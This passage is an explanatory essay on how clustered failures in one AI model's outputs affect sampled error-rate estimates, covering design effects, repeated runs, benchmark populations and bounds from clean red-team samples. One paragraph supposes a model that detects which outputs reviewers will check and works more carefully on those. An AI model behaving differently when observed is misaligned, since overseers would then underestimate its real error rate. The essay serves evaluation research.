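# Correlated failures across the outputs of a single AI model, and what they do to estimates of its error rate

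## What an error rate measures and how one model's failures come to cluster

The error rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that are wrong. A model in regular use can produce more text in a day than its owners could read in a year, so they check some of the outputs and estimate the error rate from those. The statistical methods for this are well established, but they work best when finding one wrong output gives no hint about the next. The outputs of a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more of it) often do give such hints, because they all come from the same model, frequently under the same instructions, and its mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of input. Depending on how a reviewer picks them, 400 checked outputs can give no more information about the error rate than 50 independent ones would.

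Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarize claim letters, and in October the model writes 200,000 summaries. A reviewer compares 400 of them with the letters, finds 8 with a serious mistake, and reports an error rate of 2%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The reviewer observed the 2% in those 400 summaries and uses the 1.4-point margin to extend it to the 199,600 that nobody read. Whether that margin is right depends on how the reviewer picked the 400 and on how the model fails.

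*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review that found only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) reported any statistics.

### What the margin depends on

An error rate describes a stated set of outputs, called its population. Here the population is the set of summaries written in October. The letters they summarize are the model's traffic, meaning the inputs it receives in use over a stated period. The model may well have a different error rate on December's traffic, which includes letters about burst pipes and storm damage. The same issue arises in testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The estimate for the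 broader universe has a wider interval because the benchmark questions are only a sample of it.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same letter can yield a sound summary on one run and a bad one on the next. The failure probability of an input, p(x), is the chance that the model errs on input x when run with a new random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). The error rate, p, is the average of p(x) over the traffic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test scores the same way, with each score equal to a long-run mean for that question plus a random remainder. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, p(x) is one minus that mean.

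An average can hide very different spreads. Suppose every letter has a 2% chance of a bad summary. Or suppose that 2% of the letters are handwritten, that the model botches every one of those, and that it never errs on a typed letter. The error rate is 2% either way. Miller's decomposition makes the difference precise. The variance of a single checked output is

p(1 − p) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

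where Var[p(x)] is the variation between inputs and the other term is the average randomness that remains once the input is fixed. With p = 0.02 the total is 0.0196 in both cases. When every letter carries the same small risk, all of it is randomness within letters. When only handwritten letters fail, all of it is variation between letters.

Real tasks mix the two in different proportions. NIST describes two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on any single table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. p(x) can also rise gradually. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that accuracy on arithmetic and similar repetitive tasks mostly follows a two-parameter function of task complexity. They argue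 that small errors in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each piece of text to the others, accumulate until they cross a threshold.

The method of sampling comes next. In a simple random sample, every set of n outputs has the same chance of selection, as if the reviewer had pulled 400 numbered slips from a drum of 200,000. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples, and for a simple random sample the textbook formula is

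√(p(1 − p)/n)

The reviewer does not know p, so she uses her estimate of 0.02 and gets a standard error of √(0.0196/400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 0.6% to 3.4%. The 95% refers to coverage, which is how often intervals built by a method contain the true value. If many reviewers each drew their own 400 summaries and did the same calculation, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true error rate.

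In small samples, textbook 95% intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time, even when errors aren't clustered. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, uses a different formula and runs from about 1.0% to 3.9% for 8 errors in 400, a modest correction to the textbook interval.

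The margin of error is also calculated as if the reviewer's verdicts were correct. This is a concern when another language model does the grading. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw grades from such a judge produce too many false positives, and that, by many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with human raters.

The textbook formula uses only p and n, not how p(x) is spread, so the insurer gets the same margin whether the risk is even or confined to handwritten letters. This is correct if the reviewer draws summaries by lottery, because handwritten letters then turn up roughly in proportion and the concentration of errors does not make the overall rate any less precise. The margin is too narrow when outputs enter the sample in groups whose errors are correlated. A reviewer might take 20 batches of 20 letters, each batch from a single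 branch office, or run 100 letters four times each. If one summary is wrong, others in its group are then more likely to be wrong, and the effective sample size, the number of outputs in a simple random sample that would give the same precision, drops below 400. Miller warns that pooling repeated answers as if each were a new question violates the assumption of independent draws.

### Causes that a model's outputs share

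Outputs in a group fail together because they share a source of error, which can be the model's weights, its prompt or its training data.

A language model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine what it computes. Every input passes through the same weights, and similar inputs set off similar computations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, works out which month falls six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons take part in the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The model correctly answered 82% of month questions with steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came on questions where the answer fell past December. Even when its final answer was wrong, it had often done the addition correctly.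 When the researchers transplanted the internal state from wrongly answered month questions into a plain addition problem, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of attempts. A firm that used this model to compute renewal dates would probably find its errors concentrated among contracts that renew the following year.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, intervened on the weights directly. They assembled sets of word problems, each built on one pattern of reasoning that a model kept getting wrong, and searched for rows of weights that, when silenced, would turn wrong answers into right ones. For one Llama model and a family of problems about percentage risk, silencing 0.6% of the eligible rows raised accuracy from 6% to 95%. The search had used many of those problems, so better evidence comes from reworded versions it had not used, where accuracy rose from 26% to 92%. Random sets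 of the same number of rows, put through the same optimization on some of the patterns, helped little or not at all. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Across five patterns, the gain on reworded problems averaged 46 percentage points for the Llama model but only 15 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

Some kinds of error may not come from a small, identifiable part of the network. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) tested compact subnetworks that are supposed to explain a model's behaviour. On one language task with GPT-2 small, an old model, the subnetworks matched the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Errors can still cluster wherever the fault lies, because clustering only requires similar inputs to go through similar computations.

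System prompts are a simpler cause of clustered failures. In most products, the operator writes this standing instruction once and attaches it to every conversation. If a shop's prompt gives a 14-day return period after the shop has moved to 30 days, every customer who asks about returns is likely to get the wrong answer. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered many unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that the prompt had been changed without authorization. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) covers a second episode that July, after which xAI removed a directive from the prompt. Failures like these cluster in time. A reviewer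 who drew all 400 replies from 13 May would have seen none of the South Africa remarks, but would have seen many in a sample from the bad hours.

A gap or a wrong pattern in a model's training data affects every input that depends on it. Birthdays are a clear example of facts where gaps matter, since they can't be worked out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on raw text. It shows that their error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. A program that wrote short biographies with such a model would make errors mostly on people whom few documents mention.

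The rewards developers use in later training can also create a pattern. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit, rather than an error, in which its models started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Responses under an optional "Nerdy" personality prompt made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The prompt was only part of the cause. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured creature metaphors, and the habit then spread to responses without the prompt.

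### Concentration, repetition and agreement between models

People use "correlated errors" for claims that are easy to mix up. One is that errors concentrate on certain input types, meaning groups of inputs that share a feature affecting whether the model fails, such as a template, language or document format. The average of p(x), the probability that the model fails on input x, is then much higher in some groups than in others. Another claim is that repeated answers to the same input agree, which happens when p(x) is close to 0 or 1 for each input.

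A model's errors can be concentrated in one type of input without recurring on every run of the same input, and they can recur on every run without being concentrated in a recognizable type. If the model fails on half its runs for every handwritten letter and never on a typed one, its errors are concentrated in handwritten letters, but repeated runs on the same handwritten letter often disagree. If it always fails on certain letters and never on the rest, and those letters have no discernible pattern, repeated runs agree perfectly even though no type of input accounts for the errors.

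Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, also makes its repeated answers agree more. In one of Miller's worked examples, the model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The average score stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

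Two answers agree, in the sense used here, if both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. A self-consistent error meets a stricter standard, because the model must give the same wrong answer every time someone asks the question. This distinction doesn't affect the error rate, since three different wrong dates still count as three errors, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to catch errors by asking twice.

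Errors can cluster by kind of mistake as well as by type of input. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, observed models using Python function names in TypeScript code, a mistake that could occur on almost any programming task. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, three simple filters caught 75% of the faulty TypeScript outputs. For Gemma3-12B, the top three filters caught none, so not every model's mistakes are this repetitive.

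Different models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. This matters for whether one model can check another, but the margin of error around a single model's error rate depends on how concentrated that model's own failures are and how often they repeat.

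The reasoning also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone checks its output. If a model could detect which outputs a reviewer would see and worked more carefully on those, even a perfectly random sample would understate its overall error rate. Estimating that rate would require analyzing incentives and detection as well as sampling.

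## When clustering makes a sampled error rate less precise

Suppose the 200,000 letters the insurer received in October followed 200 templates, such as a garage's repair estimate or a hospital's discharge form, with 1,000 letters per template. The model fails on every letter that follows one of 6 templates and succeeds on all the others, so its error rate is 6/200, or 3%. The reviewer knows none of this. She has time to check 400 summaries and has to decide how to pick them.

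If she draws the 400 at random from the whole month, the textbook formula correctly gives a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/400), about 0.85 percentage points. But if the summaries are stored in one folder per template, she might save time by opening 20 folders at random and checking 20 summaries in each. Her standard error would then be about 3.8 points, because summaries in the same folder always get the same verdict, so her 400 verdicts contain only as much information as 20 independent ones.

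### From correlated errors to the design effect

Most real cases fall between these two, and one derivation covers them all. Each checked output scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the estimated error rate is the average score. Each score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of the scores is the sum of their variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different scores, where covariance measures how far two scores tend to rise and fall together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the covariance of two scores from the same group divided by the variance of one score, so that covariance is ρp(1 − p). Scores from different groups have zero covariance, provided the reviewer draws the groups independently.

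It remains to count the pairs. When n outputs come in groups of m, each output shares its group with m − 1 others, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs within groups. So

Var(sum) = n·p(1 − p) + n(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p)

The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this expression divided by n²:

Var(average) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in the first brackets is the textbook variance for a simple random sample. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the ratio of the actual variance to the textbook one. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

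In the folder example ρ is 1 and m is 20, so the design effect is 20, the 400 outputs give only as much precision as 20 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.85 × √20, or 3.8 points. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, the sample would be equivalent to 38 independent outputs, and the standard error would be about 2.8 points. ρ would be about 0.5 if the model failed half the time on each of 12 templates, instead of every time on 6.

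The derivation gives every score the same variance, even when some templates always fail and others never do. Before the reviewer opens a folder, she doesn't know which kind of template she will get, so each summary in her sample has the same 3% chance of being bad. The variance is calculated from that chance.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a broader version of the formula on intuitive grounds. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derived it from the same assumptions of equal variances, one correlation within groups and none between them. Kish's version also covers samples in which some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, so that the reviewer has to weight the verdicts to compensate. Unequal weights multiply the design effect by a further factor, which is 1.25 if half the outputs carry three times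 the weight of the other half.

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to safety tests, which often consist of many paraphrases generated from a modest number of templates. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, families of 10 prompts give a design effect of 1.9. Families of 25 give 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. Because the design effect changes with group size, it isn't safe to copy it from one test to another. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the same warning about household surveys, where the design effect also includes the effects of weighting and stratification.

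Groups are rarely all the same size. The argument about pairs still works, except that a group of size mᵢ now contributes mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) ordered pairs. The design effect becomes

1 + (m* − 1)ρ, where m* = Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ

Here m* is an average group size that weights each group by its number of outputs, so larger groups count more. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the equivalent formula m* = (1 + CV²)m̄, where m̄ is the mean group size and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean.

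Suppose the reviewer checks 4 summaries in each of ten folders and 36 in each of the other ten. The mean is still 20, but m* is 32.8, and with ρ = 0.5 the design effect rises from 10.5 to 16.9. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the plain mean as a reasonable approximation, which it is when the number of summaries checked per folder is similar. Using the mean here would understate the standard error by about a fifth.

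An effective sample size describes variance, and it can mislead a reviewer who treats it as a number of trials. Kaur advises against using it in an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Anglin uses it in the Wilson formula, after a further correction for having few groups, and in simulations the resulting intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The substitution can therefore work as an approximation, but it has no exact guarantee.

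### Repeated runs on the same input

A reviewer who has only a few letters might run the model several times on each one and check every summary. The runs on one letter then form a cluster, and p(x), the probability that the model fails on letter x, determines how closely they agree.

Take a random letter x and run the model on it twice, with independent random seeds. Given the letter, each run fails with probability p(x), so both fail with probability p(x)². Averaged over all letters, the chance that both fail is E[p(x)²]. The covariance of the two scores is this quantity minus p², which is exactly the variance of p(x). Dividing by the variance of a single score gives

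ρ = Var[p(x)] / (p(1 − p))

ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between inputs. If every letter has the same 3% risk, ρ is 0 and a second run on the same letter is as informative as a run on a new one. If each letter either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1 and a second run on the same letter adds no information.

K runs on one input are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent outputs. As K grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it if ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, two runs are equivalent to 1.33 independent outputs, ten to 1.82, and a million to less than 2. In Miller's example with p(x) spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is one third and the limit is 3. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

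The limit applies to the error rate over all the traffic. Someone who wants to know how often the model fails on one particular letter can run the model on it a thousand times and count each run as a separate observation, because the estimate only has to cover that letter.

The same limit applies to any sample taken entirely from one group, such as a single day's log, if its outputs share a correlation ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI answers, inverts the formula to show that matching n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations from one correlated group. With ρ = 0.05, it takes 19 correlated observations to match 10 independent ones and 361 to match 19, and no number of them can match 20.

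Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, find the same limit for a model that rates each item several times. The arithmetic is identical, but their ρ measures the correlation between ratings only among items with the same true label, so it can't be used interchangeably with the ρ of an overall error rate.

Repetition still pays if new inputs are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget. Written in terms of ρ, it is

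√[ ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (cost of a new input / cost of one more run) ]

With ρ = 0.5, a test author who spends nine times as much on writing a problem as on running it once should run each problem three times. The insurer's letters are free, and nearly all of its expense is the reviewer's time checking summaries. Checking another summary of the same letter takes her as long as checking a summary of a new one, so she should run each letter once and spend her time on more letters.

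The table compares ways of arriving at 400 checked summaries when the error rate is 3%.

| How the 400 enter the sample | ρ | Design effect | Worth in independent outputs | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | does not matter | 1 | 400 | 0.85 |
| 100 random letters, 4 runs each | 1 | 4 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 20 templates, 20 letters each | 0.5 | 10.5 | 38 | 2.8 |
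| 20 templates, half with 4 letters and half with 36 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 20 templates, 20 letters each | 1 | 20 | 20 | 3.8 |

Repeated runs also make it easy to confuse the error rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The card reports four prompts on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. On one of the four prompts, only about half the model's responses were harmful.

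### Random draws keep the textbook standard error

Even when a model's errors cluster heavily, a simple random sample keeps its textbook standard error, and the template example shows why.

Two independent random draws from the October summaries can produce 200 × 200 = 40,000 equally likely combinations of templates. Both summaries are bad when both templates are among the 6 bad ones, which happens in 36 combinations, including 6 where both draws hit the same template. The chance of two bad summaries is therefore 36/40,000 = 0.0009, which is exactly 0.03². Learning that one draw was bad doesn't change the odds for the other, because the second summary is picked without regard to the first.

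Two summaries from the same template always succeed or fail together. But random draws land on the same template only by chance, and the slightly lower odds that two summaries from different templates will both fail cancel out the effect. The standard error for 400 random draws would still be 0.85 points if, instead of failing on 6 templates out of 200, the model failed on a single template that made up 3% of the traffic, or on the same share of scattered letters with nothing in common.

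(A reviewer who never picks the same summary twice does very slightly better than this. With 400 out of 200,000, the difference is about a tenth of one percent.)

The standard error describes only the uncertainty in the overall rate. A random sample of 400 letters contains about two per template, too few to show reliably which templates fail. When failures are rare, a random sample may easily contain no failures.

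### What goes wrong when outputs arrive in groups

Reviewers more often draw cluster samples by accident than by design, because of how a company generates or stores its outputs. Test authors fill in templates, logging systems store whole chat sessions, and engineers export a single day's log. This clustering reduces precision only if the causes of failure are concentrated in particular groups. A misreading early in a chat session, for example, can spoil every later reply. If each day's post contains the 200 templates in the usual proportions, a sample of 20 summaries from each of 20 random days has a ρ near zero and is about as good as a simple random sample. If someone breaks the system prompt for an afternoon, as happened with Grok, error rates differ between days and ρ rises.

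The folder sample does not bias the estimated error rate. The reviewer opens 20 of 200 folders and checks 20 of the 1,000 summaries in each, so every summary has the same chance of selection. If she repeated the exercise many times, her estimates would average 3%, the true rate. No single estimate could be exactly right, because each would be a multiple of 5%.

The textbook standard error is biased downwards. In the folder example, the textbook formula gives about 0.6 points on average, while the estimates actually have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. More than half of the samples contain no bad folder, and for those the formula gives zero.

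The textbook 95% interval contains the true error rate of 3% only about a third of the time. With one bad folder, the estimate is 5% and the interval runs from 2.9% to 7.1%, which just includes the true rate. With no bad folders, or with two or more, the interval misses it. The Wilson interval is usually an improvement, but here it never contains 3%, because with one bad folder it starts at 3.3%.

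Real cases are usually milder. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that was right on 90% of the texts. Its accuracy varied somewhat from person to person, with ρ around 0.1. In samples with about three texts per person, bootstrap intervals (built by repeatedly redrawing from the sample) contained the true value about 92% of the time when the redrawing didn't account for who wrote each text. They missed it more often with about 30 texts per person, as expected from the design effect.

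A grouped sample can also bias the estimate itself if some outputs are more likely to be selected than others and nobody corrects for it. Suppose one folder holds 50,000 summaries and another holds 50, and the reviewer picks folders with equal probability and takes 20 summaries from each. A summary in the small folder is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample. Her unweighted average estimates the average error rate across folders, which may be far from the error rate across all summaries. A wider margin of error doesn't correct this bias, so she needs to weight the summaries or choose folders differently.

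### The sampling design decides whether to adjust

Similar outputs within a group don't always call for a clustering adjustment. The economics paper *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues against adjusting for similarity just as a precaution. Much of the paper concerns the effects of treatments or policies, but it makes this point with a simple average. If a researcher draws people at random from a population, she doesn't need to adjust for the regions they live in, even if people in the same region resemble one another. If she adjusts anyway, her intervals will be too wide, possibly by a lot.

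In the template example, suppose a reviewer adjusts the standard error from the simple random sample of 400 for clustering by template. The average template contributes two letters, but chance makes the numbers uneven, so m* is about 3. With ρ = 1, the design effect is also about 3, and the adjusted standard error is about 1.5 points, while the correct figure is still 0.85. If she believed the adjusted figure, she would think she needed 1,200 summaries to reach the precision she already has with 400.

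She also can't tell from her data alone whether clustering has made her estimate less precise. Suppose she has 400 verdicts, 20 from each of 20 templates, and every template is all good or all bad. If she drew those 20 templates from 200, her standard error is several times the textbook value. If the insurer has only those 20 templates, her estimate is exactly right because she has sampled them all. Her spreadsheet would be identical in both cases. Abadie and colleagues write of their own setting that information about the need to adjust for clustered sampling "must come from outside the sample". Whoever draws the sample therefore has to record how they drew it.

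Standard clustering formulas assume that the sampled groups are a tiny fraction of all the groups, so they overstate the standard error when the sample includes a larger share. The 20 folders are a tenth of the total, and allowing for this lowers the standard error from 3.8 points to 3.6. With 100 folders and 4 summaries from each, it falls from 1.7 points to 1.2. Abadie and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy in a sample of 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, which they used to estimate the earnings gap between people with and without some college education. Clustering by state gave a standard error about 23 times as large as the unclustered one. Their own method, which accounts for the sample including every state, gave one about 3 times as large as the unclustered one.

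An older view holds that the reviewer should adjust for clustering even when the sample is random. Its statistical model gives each group its own random effect and assumes that new effects would be drawn each time the study was repeated. On this view, the 6 bad templates are a matter of chance, and another October might have brought 3 or 10. Abadie and colleagues object that the researcher must then assume a particular structure for those effects, and they prefer to ask about the population that actually exists. They are clearly right about the error rate of October's summaries, since October happened only once. The older view becomes useful when the question is no longer about those summaries alone.

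### Conclusions about other traffic and future batches

Suppose the insurer wants to know the error rate for next year, when its correspondents will have replaced all 200 templates. If the new templates come from the same sort of process, which is a generous assumption, each has the same chance of making the model fail as October's templates had. October's 200 templates are then a sample from a larger population, and even a random sample of letters is clustered with respect to that population. The standard error for the 400 random letters becomes about 1.5 points, which was the wrong figure when the insurer wanted only October's error rate.

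If the reviewer read all 200,000 October summaries, she would know October's error rate exactly. As an estimate of the long-run rate, it would still have a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or 1.2 percentage points, because the month contained only 200 templates. No standard error computed from October accounts for later changes in the process that produces the templates, such as a shift to longer templates or smaller print.

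Clustering also matters to anyone planning for a particular batch, even if they know the error rate exactly. Suppose 400 letters will arrive on Monday. If they come independently from the usual traffic, the number of bad summaries will average 12, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If they come as 20 bulk mailings of 20 letters, each on a single template, the average is still 12 but the standard deviation is about 15. More than half of such Mondays would bring no bad summaries, and about one in eight would bring 40 or more. The formula is the same as before, except that the design effect now multiplies the variance of the count. A random sample of past traffic gives a good estimate of the average but doesn't show how much the count will vary between Mondays, so a manager deciding how many people should be on hand to correct summaries also needs to know whether the letters will arrive independently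 or in bulk mailings.

### Are test questions a sample or the whole population?

A firm can usually say which population it means when it samples traffic, but people disagree about which population a benchmark represents, because its questions are a fixed list that nobody drew from a larger one.

Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population of similar questions, because the test is meant to measure an underlying skill. If we are instead interested in just the questions on the test, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness in the model's answers.

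If a benchmark has one question for each of the 200 templates, and the model fails the same 6 every time, its error rate is 3%. The standard error is zero on the fixed-list view and 1.2 percentage points on Miller's view. Rerunning the benchmark would not reduce Miller's standard error.

The choice also determines how to treat related questions. Some reading tests, for example, ask several questions about each passage. On Miller's view, the passages are drawn from a larger population, so the analyst has to adjust for the grouping. If only the questions on the list matter, the passages are not a sample, and correlation between questions on the same passage does not make the error rate less precise.

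NIST's two kinds of accuracy match these views, and NIST leaves the evaluator to choose between them. The choice can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population. For models that classify texts, Anglin suggests treating the collection from which the checked texts came as a sample if people will apply the classifier to texts outside it, and as the full population if they never will.

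By that criterion Miller's view suits most uses of benchmarks, since people almost always buy a model for tasks other than the questions on a test. Its weakness is that it assumes the questions were drawn at random. Zhou and colleagues built their test from the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and they concede that treating these as a sample from a larger population is "an idealisation". An interval calculated on Miller's assumption allows for chance variation in a random draw that never took place, but not for the effect of how the questions were actually chosen. It is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about new questions.

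The fixed-list view avoids that assumption and suits some jobs. A developer who reruns the same 200 questions after every update wants to know whether the model has got worse on those questions. A bank may likewise have a list of transactions that its model must always handle correctly. Rerunning the test measures the uncertainty that remains when the questions are fixed. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) studied how repeats affect the average score and its interval on tests of reasoning about compass directions. It notes that some models' answers vary even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. But repeating the same questions doesn't measure how the model would do on different ones.

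Pooling all the runs and applying the textbook formula gives the wrong variance, whether the error rate is meant to cover new questions or only the fixed list. With N questions and R runs of each, the pooled variance is p(1 − p)/(NR). For new questions, the true variance is larger by the design effect, 1 + (R − 1)ρ. For the fixed list, it is only 1 − ρ times the pooled variance, because differences between questions no longer count. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each question, and ρ was about 0.74 for the typical model. By these formulas, the pooled interval should be about half the correct width for new questions and twice the correct width for the fixed list. When measured directly, it was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 and too wide by a factor of 1.96, respectively.

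Readers could calculate whichever interval they need if a published score came with the number of questions, the number of runs per question and ρ. According to Kaur, almost no published safety results include ρ or an effective sample size.

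## Failures confined to rare inputs and samples that find none

A reviewer who opens 20 of the insurer's 200 template folders gets an estimate that averages 3%, the true error rate, yet more often than not the estimate is zero. To miss all 6 failing templates, she has to leave every one of them among the 180 folders she doesn't open. The probability of that is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) × (175/195) = 0.527

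The other 47% of samples contain at least one failing template. Their estimates average 6.3%, more than double the true rate, so the average over all samples, including the zeros, equals the true rate.

| Estimated error rate | 20 folders, 20 letters from each | 400 letters at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 52.7% of samples | 0.0005% of samples |
| Above 0%, below 5% | never | 98.0% |
| 5% or more, below 10% | 36.1% | 2.0% |
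| 10% or more, below 15% | 9.8% | almost never |
| 15% or more | 1.4% | almost never |

With 400 letters drawn at random, the chance of finding no failures is 0.97⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 200,000. The estimated failure rate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

The rarer the failing type, the more lopsided the folder estimates become. If the model failed on only one template, giving an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer would report zero 90% of the time and 5%, ten times the true rate, the rest of the time. Her method would still be unbiased, because her estimates would average 0.5% over many samples. But a manager who investigates only after a bad check is acting on a single sample, and most single samples give an estimate that is too low.

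### The rule of three

A clean sample still puts a limit on the error rate. If the model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

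A model that never fails would produce the same clean sample, so the bound is not an estimate of the error rate. A probability distribution for the rate requires a prior, which states what rates seemed plausible beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers when a sample contains no events. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.6%.

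Suppose the 300 clean outputs came from 30 templates with 10 letters each, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the outputs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 5.5% instead of 1%.

This substitution is only approximate, because the bound depends on the chance of a clean sample, which can differ between two sets of templates with the same design effect. A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which uses the model for repeated attempts at a problem, gives the two parameters that produce an average rate p and a correlation ρ:

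α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

After i clean letters on a template, the chance that the next one is wrong is α/(α + β + i). With ρ = 0.5 this is p/(i + 1), which gives p for the first letter, p/2 for the second and p/3 for the third. Ten clean letters on one template therefore provide as much evidence as about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 independent ones. Thirty such templates provide as much as 88 independent letters, so the bound is 3/88, or 3.4%.

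The bound depends on assuming a beta distribution, and other distributions with a ρ of 0.5 give different bounds. If the risky templates failed on about half their letters and the rest never failed, the bound would be 5.0%. If about half of the errors came from templates that always fail, and the remaining errors were spread evenly across the other templates, the bound would be 1.8%.

More seriously, the reviewer needs a value for ρ, and she can't estimate how failures cluster from a sample that contains none. Her 300 clean letters give a bound of 1% if ρ is 0, and 9.5% if ρ is 1, because each template then counts as a single trial. Without earlier data on the model's failures, 9.5% is the only one of these figures she can defend, because it holds for any ρ.

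Checking more letters from the same templates helps very little. Under the beta-binomial model, with an error rate of 3% and ρ of 0.5, a template has a 92% chance of showing no errors in 10 letters and an 80% chance of showing none in 1,000.

### What a clean red-team test supports

In red-team tests, people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, and developers often report that few or none appeared. Kaur works out how much such a result should change the mind of someone who is unsure whether the model's harm rate is p or half of p. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

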